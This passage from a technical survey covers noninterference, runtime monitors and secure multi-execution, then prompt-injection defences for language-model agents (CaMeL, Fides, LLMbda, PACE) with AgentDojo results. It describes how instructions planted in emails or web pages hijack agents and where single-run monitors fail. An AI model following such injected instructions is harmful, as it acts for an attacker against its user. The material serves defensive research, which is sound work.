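One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice. If the results differ, it returns the first, and otherwise it starts again. If the probability of 0 is always p, then 01 and 10 each have probability p(1 − p), so the outcome is fair. But suppose the probability of 0 can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. Is the outcome still fair, however it varies?

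Gerlach and colleagues treat the choice of bias as a policy and give a reward of 1 for ending with 01 and −1 for ending with 10. The expected reward is then the probability of ending with 01 minus the probability of ending with 10. They settle the question by computing the largest and smallest possible expected rewards.

To get the largest, the policy uses 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second. In each round, 01 has probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501 and 10 has probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. Since the method repeats until one of them occurs, the expected reward is

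(0.2501 − 0.2301) / (0.2501 + 0.2301) ≈ 0.042.

Reversing the order of the two biases gives −0.042, the smallest possible value. Exact equality therefore fails, but the probabilities never differ by more than 0.042. The algorithm confirms that the requirement holds with a tolerance of 0.1.

Maximising this reward alone would favour the most unfair choice of biases. No other single reward would rank all the nearly fair choices above the unfair ones on both sides. The requirement sets two limits on one expected reward, and each can be checked separately.

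The bit service also fits this class if h determines the starting state. The probabilities of outputting 1 from the two starting states, p₀ and p₁, must then be equal. The difference p₀ − p₁ ranges from −1, for "copy", to 1, for "negation". Since 0 is in this range, a suitable policy exists. The algorithm constructs one by mixing the two leaky services equally, which again is safe only if the choice stays hidden. The problem can be much harder if the policy must use neither memory nor randomness. Deciding whether such a policy can make two probabilities exactly equal is NP-complete in general, although "always 0" is an easy solution here.

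The method can also handle several comparisons at once. In another example, a policy chooses a bias from 0.59 to 0.61 for each coin toss to simulate a fair six-sided die. It can satisfy all the comparisons with a tolerance of 0.13 using one standard procedure for turning coin tosses into die rolls, but needs a tolerance of 0.15 using another.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method |
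|---|---|
| All runs must have the same output | Deduct points for any two runs with different outputs |
| Outputs may be random, and leaks can show only in single steps | Convex reinforcement learning |
| Outputs may be random, and leaks can show in patterns over several steps | Compare whole runs, including pairs with the same secret |
| Several agents must coordinate over time | HypRL if they can see everything, HyPOLE if not |
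| One plan is enough, and the system is known and deterministic | HyperSTL planning |
| The environment has a known finite model, and the requirement compares probabilities of reaching states | The algorithms of Gerlach and colleagues |

The last two methods produce a result that is correct for the model they use. The others only train towards the requirement, so the owner has to check the finished policy.

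### Checking the finished policy

The check should use the policy exactly as it will run. Suppose training ends with p₀ = 0.49 and p₁ = 0.51. The pair score is −0.0002, which is almost perfect. But if the deployed policy always chooses its most probable action, it outputs 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1, which is the "copy" policy.

For a small model and a fixed policy, the developer can compute the exact probability of each output for each secret. For a neural network that chooses its actions deterministically, a verifier may be able to prove, using two copies of the network, that changing the secret never changes the action. If neither is feasible, the developer can still run the policy many times with each secret.

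With 10,000 runs for each secret and both p₀ and p₁ near 0.5, the 95% margin of error for p₀ − p₁ is about 0.014. A measured difference of 0.003 therefore supports the claim that the true difference is below 0.02, but no number of runs can prove that it is exactly 0. The test also has to compare whole output sequences, because testing each bit separately would miss the leak in the two-bit service.

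For rules such as "the agents never collide", the developer should count violations instead of averaging scores. If a thousand independent test runs produce no collisions, the developer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. An owner who cannot accept that rate needs a proof or a shield.

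## Checking running systems and language-model agents

Owners also check systems while they operate, because a proof done before deployment covers only the model it used and tests cover only the cases someone tried. A monitor is a program that reads runs as they happen and raises an alarm when it detects a violation. For a safety property, such as the ban on network writes after a file read, the monitor needs only the current run and can stop it just before the forbidden write.

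### What a monitor of one run can detect

A monitor that watches only one run of the bit service cannot detect that "copy" leaks without risking false alarms, because each trace of "copy" also occurs in a safe service.

The same holds for any requirement that all pairs of runs agree. A system with only one run meets such a requirement, so a monitor that sees a single run and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) confirm this limit in *Local Allow, Global Deny* for language-model agents whose guards authorise one action at a time.

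### Comparing each run with earlier ones

A monitor can avoid this limit by remembering earlier runs. In the basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes, the monitor stores every trace and tracks whether each pair of traces has violated the requirement. Once "copy" has produced (0, 0) and (1, 1), the monitor can report a leak.

*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) points out that a monitor for observational determinism has to examine every pair of traces, so each new run takes more work to check than the last. The millionth run must be compared with 999,999 earlier runs, and the first million runs form about 500 billion pairs.

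*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) reduces memory use by storing fewer traces and keeping only one copy of any beginning they share. *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup, 2019) instead turns past runs into constraints on future ones. For example, if a run with public input 5 outputs 7, the monitor only has to store the constraint that every later run with input 5 must also output 7. For a service with a million runs but only 1,000 different public inputs, the monitor stores 1,000 outputs.

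Even a correct alarm may come too late, because the first output of the pair is already public. If the monitor blocks the second output, an observer who notices the block may still infer that the secret has changed. The monitor also has nothing to compare if no two users ever send the same public input.

Some requirements cannot be checked by a monitor even if it has unlimited memory. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) considered formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G F, where F compares the current states of the two runs. They proved that no finite observation can settle such a formula if some state does not match itself under F and every state has some possible match. Noninference, which requires a counterpart run with a dummy secret, meets both conditions because a state with a real secret does not match itself but would match the same state with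 the dummy secret.

### Adding a model of the system

A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has information about what else the system could have done. Given the program y := h and the run (1, 1), for example, it can calculate that the secret 0 would have given the output 0, so one observed run is enough to prove the leak.

Stucki and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only data it uses. A program that collects a person's age and never uses it breaks this rule, but observing one run isn't enough to tell whether a different age would have changed the result. Their monitor collects runs and calls a solver that analyses the program's possible executions. This adds computation while the system operates, and the result is sometimes inconclusive because the analysis is not precise enough.

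### Tracking labels conservatively

Another option is to enforce a stricter requirement that a single run can violate. Taint tracking labels secret data and everything computed from it. It can enforce such a requirement if it also labels whatever happens because of a secret and keeps labelled data out of public outputs.

The monitor needs little memory because it keeps no old runs, but it stops some harmless programs, just as type systems reject some. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) reports that even the best implementations produce unmanageable numbers of false alarms on real programs.

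### Secure multi-execution

In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) proposed running the program once for each security level instead of looking for leaks. With two levels, the public run receives a default value in place of each secret, and only this run may produce public output. The private run receives the real secrets and produces only private output. The public output cannot depend on the secrets, because the run that produces it never receives them.

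If the default secret is 0, the method has this effect on the bit service:

| Service | Original output for h = 0 and h = 1 | Output under secure multi-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Copy | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Negation | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The safe services behave as before, and the leaky ones become safe. There are no false alarms, but the method silently changes a program whose public output should depend on a secret. A password checker, for instance, would compare every guess with the default password. The owner would have to add an exception for the permitted answer, which is a form of declassification.

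Devriese and Piessens proved that the method also closes leaks through timing and termination, provided the public run never waits for the private one. Running the copies one after the other multiplies the running time by the number of security levels, and running them in parallel takes more memory. In their tests with a JavaScript engine, some programs ran faster than usual because the copies could wait for different inputs at the same time.

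The method needs too many runs to be practical when many people have separate secrets. Each group of people may be entitled to a different combination of data, and *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) explains that the method needs a run for every combination of the labels in the input. Ten people can form 1,024 groups, and 20 can form more than a million. Algehed and Flanagan proved that any method that treats the program as a black box, makes every program secure and leaves secure programs unchanged takes time exponential in the number of people.

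### Two requirements for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads data, decides what to do and calls tools, such as one that sends email. It often reads private data and text from strangers in the same session. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The owner wants two things, both of which are forms of noninterference:

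- **Integrity.** Untrusted text must not steer consequential actions. If two runs have the same user request and the same trusted data, the agent must take the same consequential actions in both, whatever the untrusted text contains.
- **Confidentiality.** Private data must not shape public output. If two runs differ only in private data, everything an outsider can see must be the same.

Confidentiality and integrity policies both need exceptions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. The summary's text has to depend on the emails, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient should not. Allowing some untrusted data to count as trusted is called endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification.

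Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so an agent can act differently in two runs with identical inputs. Two runs with different outputs therefore no longer prove a violation, and both requirements must be stated as probabilistic noninterference.

### How many runs a statistical test needs

Suppose an agent mentions a certain topic in 5% of its public replies when a private file contains one value, and in 10% when it contains another. With 100 runs for each value, a tester would expect about 5 and 10 mentions, a difference that could easily be chance. The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ gives the number of runs needed for each value:

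n ≈ (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. For 5% and 10%, n is about 435, so the tester needs 435 pairs of runs. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 pairs.

These numbers cover one request, one pair of private values and one feature of the output. A live service rarely provides such pairs because each user has different data, so the owner has to create them in a test environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *PACE* that a finite sample can make it very unlikely that two distributions are equal, but cannot prove that they differ.

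### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Several defences restrict what the model can read when it decides what to do. They build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. A separate, quarantined model reads that data but cannot call tools. As with secure multi-execution, the reasoning is that a decision cannot depend on text that the model making it never received.

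CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has the planning model write a program from the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which lets the planner continue planning after each tool result but replaces untrusted parts of the result with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents.

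Fides gives every piece of data an integrity label and a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text based on both. A policy check allows a consequential call only if trusted data led to it, and allows data to be sent only to permitted readers.

The confidentiality guarantee of Fides, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent passes directly into an output, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or from timing. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would essentially forbid every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything private.

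They tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Using GPT-4o, an agent without defences fell for 152 attacks. Hiding untrusted data reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to 0. The checks also blocked legitimate work:

| Tasks completed without attacks (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
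| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policy checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and using the stronger model o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Other tasks conflict with the policy itself, such as those that require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

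AgentDojo scores each run separately, by whether the attacker achieved their goal. It does not compare runs with different private data, so zero successful attacks is good evidence against hijacked actions but not evidence of noninterference.

### A theorem for whole agents

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, come closer to noninterference with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. If a program sends untrusted text to the model, the model's later replies in that conversation are also untrusted, including any code it writes. A program can open a separate conversation to keep untrusted text out of the main one.

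Their main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Take two starting situations that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let μ(r) and ν(r) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the observable result r in each situation. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may not finish. The theorem implies that

Σᵣ max(μ(r), ν(r)) ≤ 1.

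"Copy" breaks this condition. It outputs 0 with probability 1 for one secret and 1 with probability 1 for the other, so the sum is 2. Suppose instead that a program outputs 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 for one secret, and 0.4 and 0.4 for the other. The sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which satisfies the condition. If a program always finishes, the sum is at most 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

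Garby and colleagues also bound the leak. Half the sum of the differences |μ(r) − ν(r)| is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, half the sum is 0.1 and the average is 0.2. If a policy check stops a run, that run counts as not finishing, so the guarantee is weaker for an agent that often gets stuck. The guarantee also doesn't cover running time.

The theorem covers every program in the language, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The interpreter that runs the agents is part of the same Lean development. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found the kind of errors in its label tracking that their theorem rules out.

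A second theorem covers endorsement, in which a program declares some untrusted data trusted. The guarantee for secrets still holds, but the endorsed data can now influence actions. A program can limit this influence by endorsing only a choice from a short list. With eight possible categories for an email, for example, the sender can influence the agent by at most three bits. The guarantees also depend on developers labelling data sources correctly and putting checks in the tools. The calculus models tools and data sources inside the program, so the theorems do not cover errors in how real external services behave.

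To measure usefulness, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times:

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
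| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Some attacked CaMeL runs did not complete, so its totals are smaller. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut its usefulness by almost half and improved measured security only slightly, because its design already stopped nearly all the attacks. Randori avoided most of this loss, partly by using endorsement. Randori's two failures came from a task where the user asked for a payment based on an untrusted file. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, about 19 percentage points for Randori with GPT-5.2 and 27 for CaMeL with its policies on.

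### Noninterference as a yardstick

Li and colleagues built PACE, which checks each tool call just before it happens. Their ideal is probabilistic noninterference, which requires that for any two secrets in the same context, the distributions of everything the agent sends out differ by at most δ. They do not claim that PACE achieves this for any value of δ.

PACE makes two checks instead. The path check records where data came from and cuts every recorded path from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. The authority check compares the effects of a tool call with what the user's request permits. Li and colleagues prove that the certified version cuts the recorded paths and allows only authorised effects, assuming the tool descriptions are complete and correct. The proof does not cover influences missing from the record, or what an observer can learn from a refusal.

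The tested version weakens this guarantee because it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts the call. A recorded path may therefore remain open. Across eight benchmarks and three models, this version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Usefulness fell by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent.

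Other defences did worse in these tests than in their developers' own. In the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks, 0.3% succeeded against CaMeL with a Qwen model, but 36% did with a GPT model. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded more often with Fides than with no defence. These figures show that results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. They do not refute the developers' figures, because the studies used different models, attacks and policies.

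An experiment on a smaller set of cases with the Qwen model shows which parts of PACE matter. These are the results for AgentDojo:

| Parts switched on | Attack success (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 |
| Path check | 0 | 13.6 |
| Authority check | 0 | 64.6 |
| All of PACE | 0 | 67.2 |

The path check, which is closer to noninterference, stopped the attacks but removed most of the agent's usefulness. The authority check also stopped them and preserved much more of that usefulness, because an action the user never authorised is a violation detectable from a single run.
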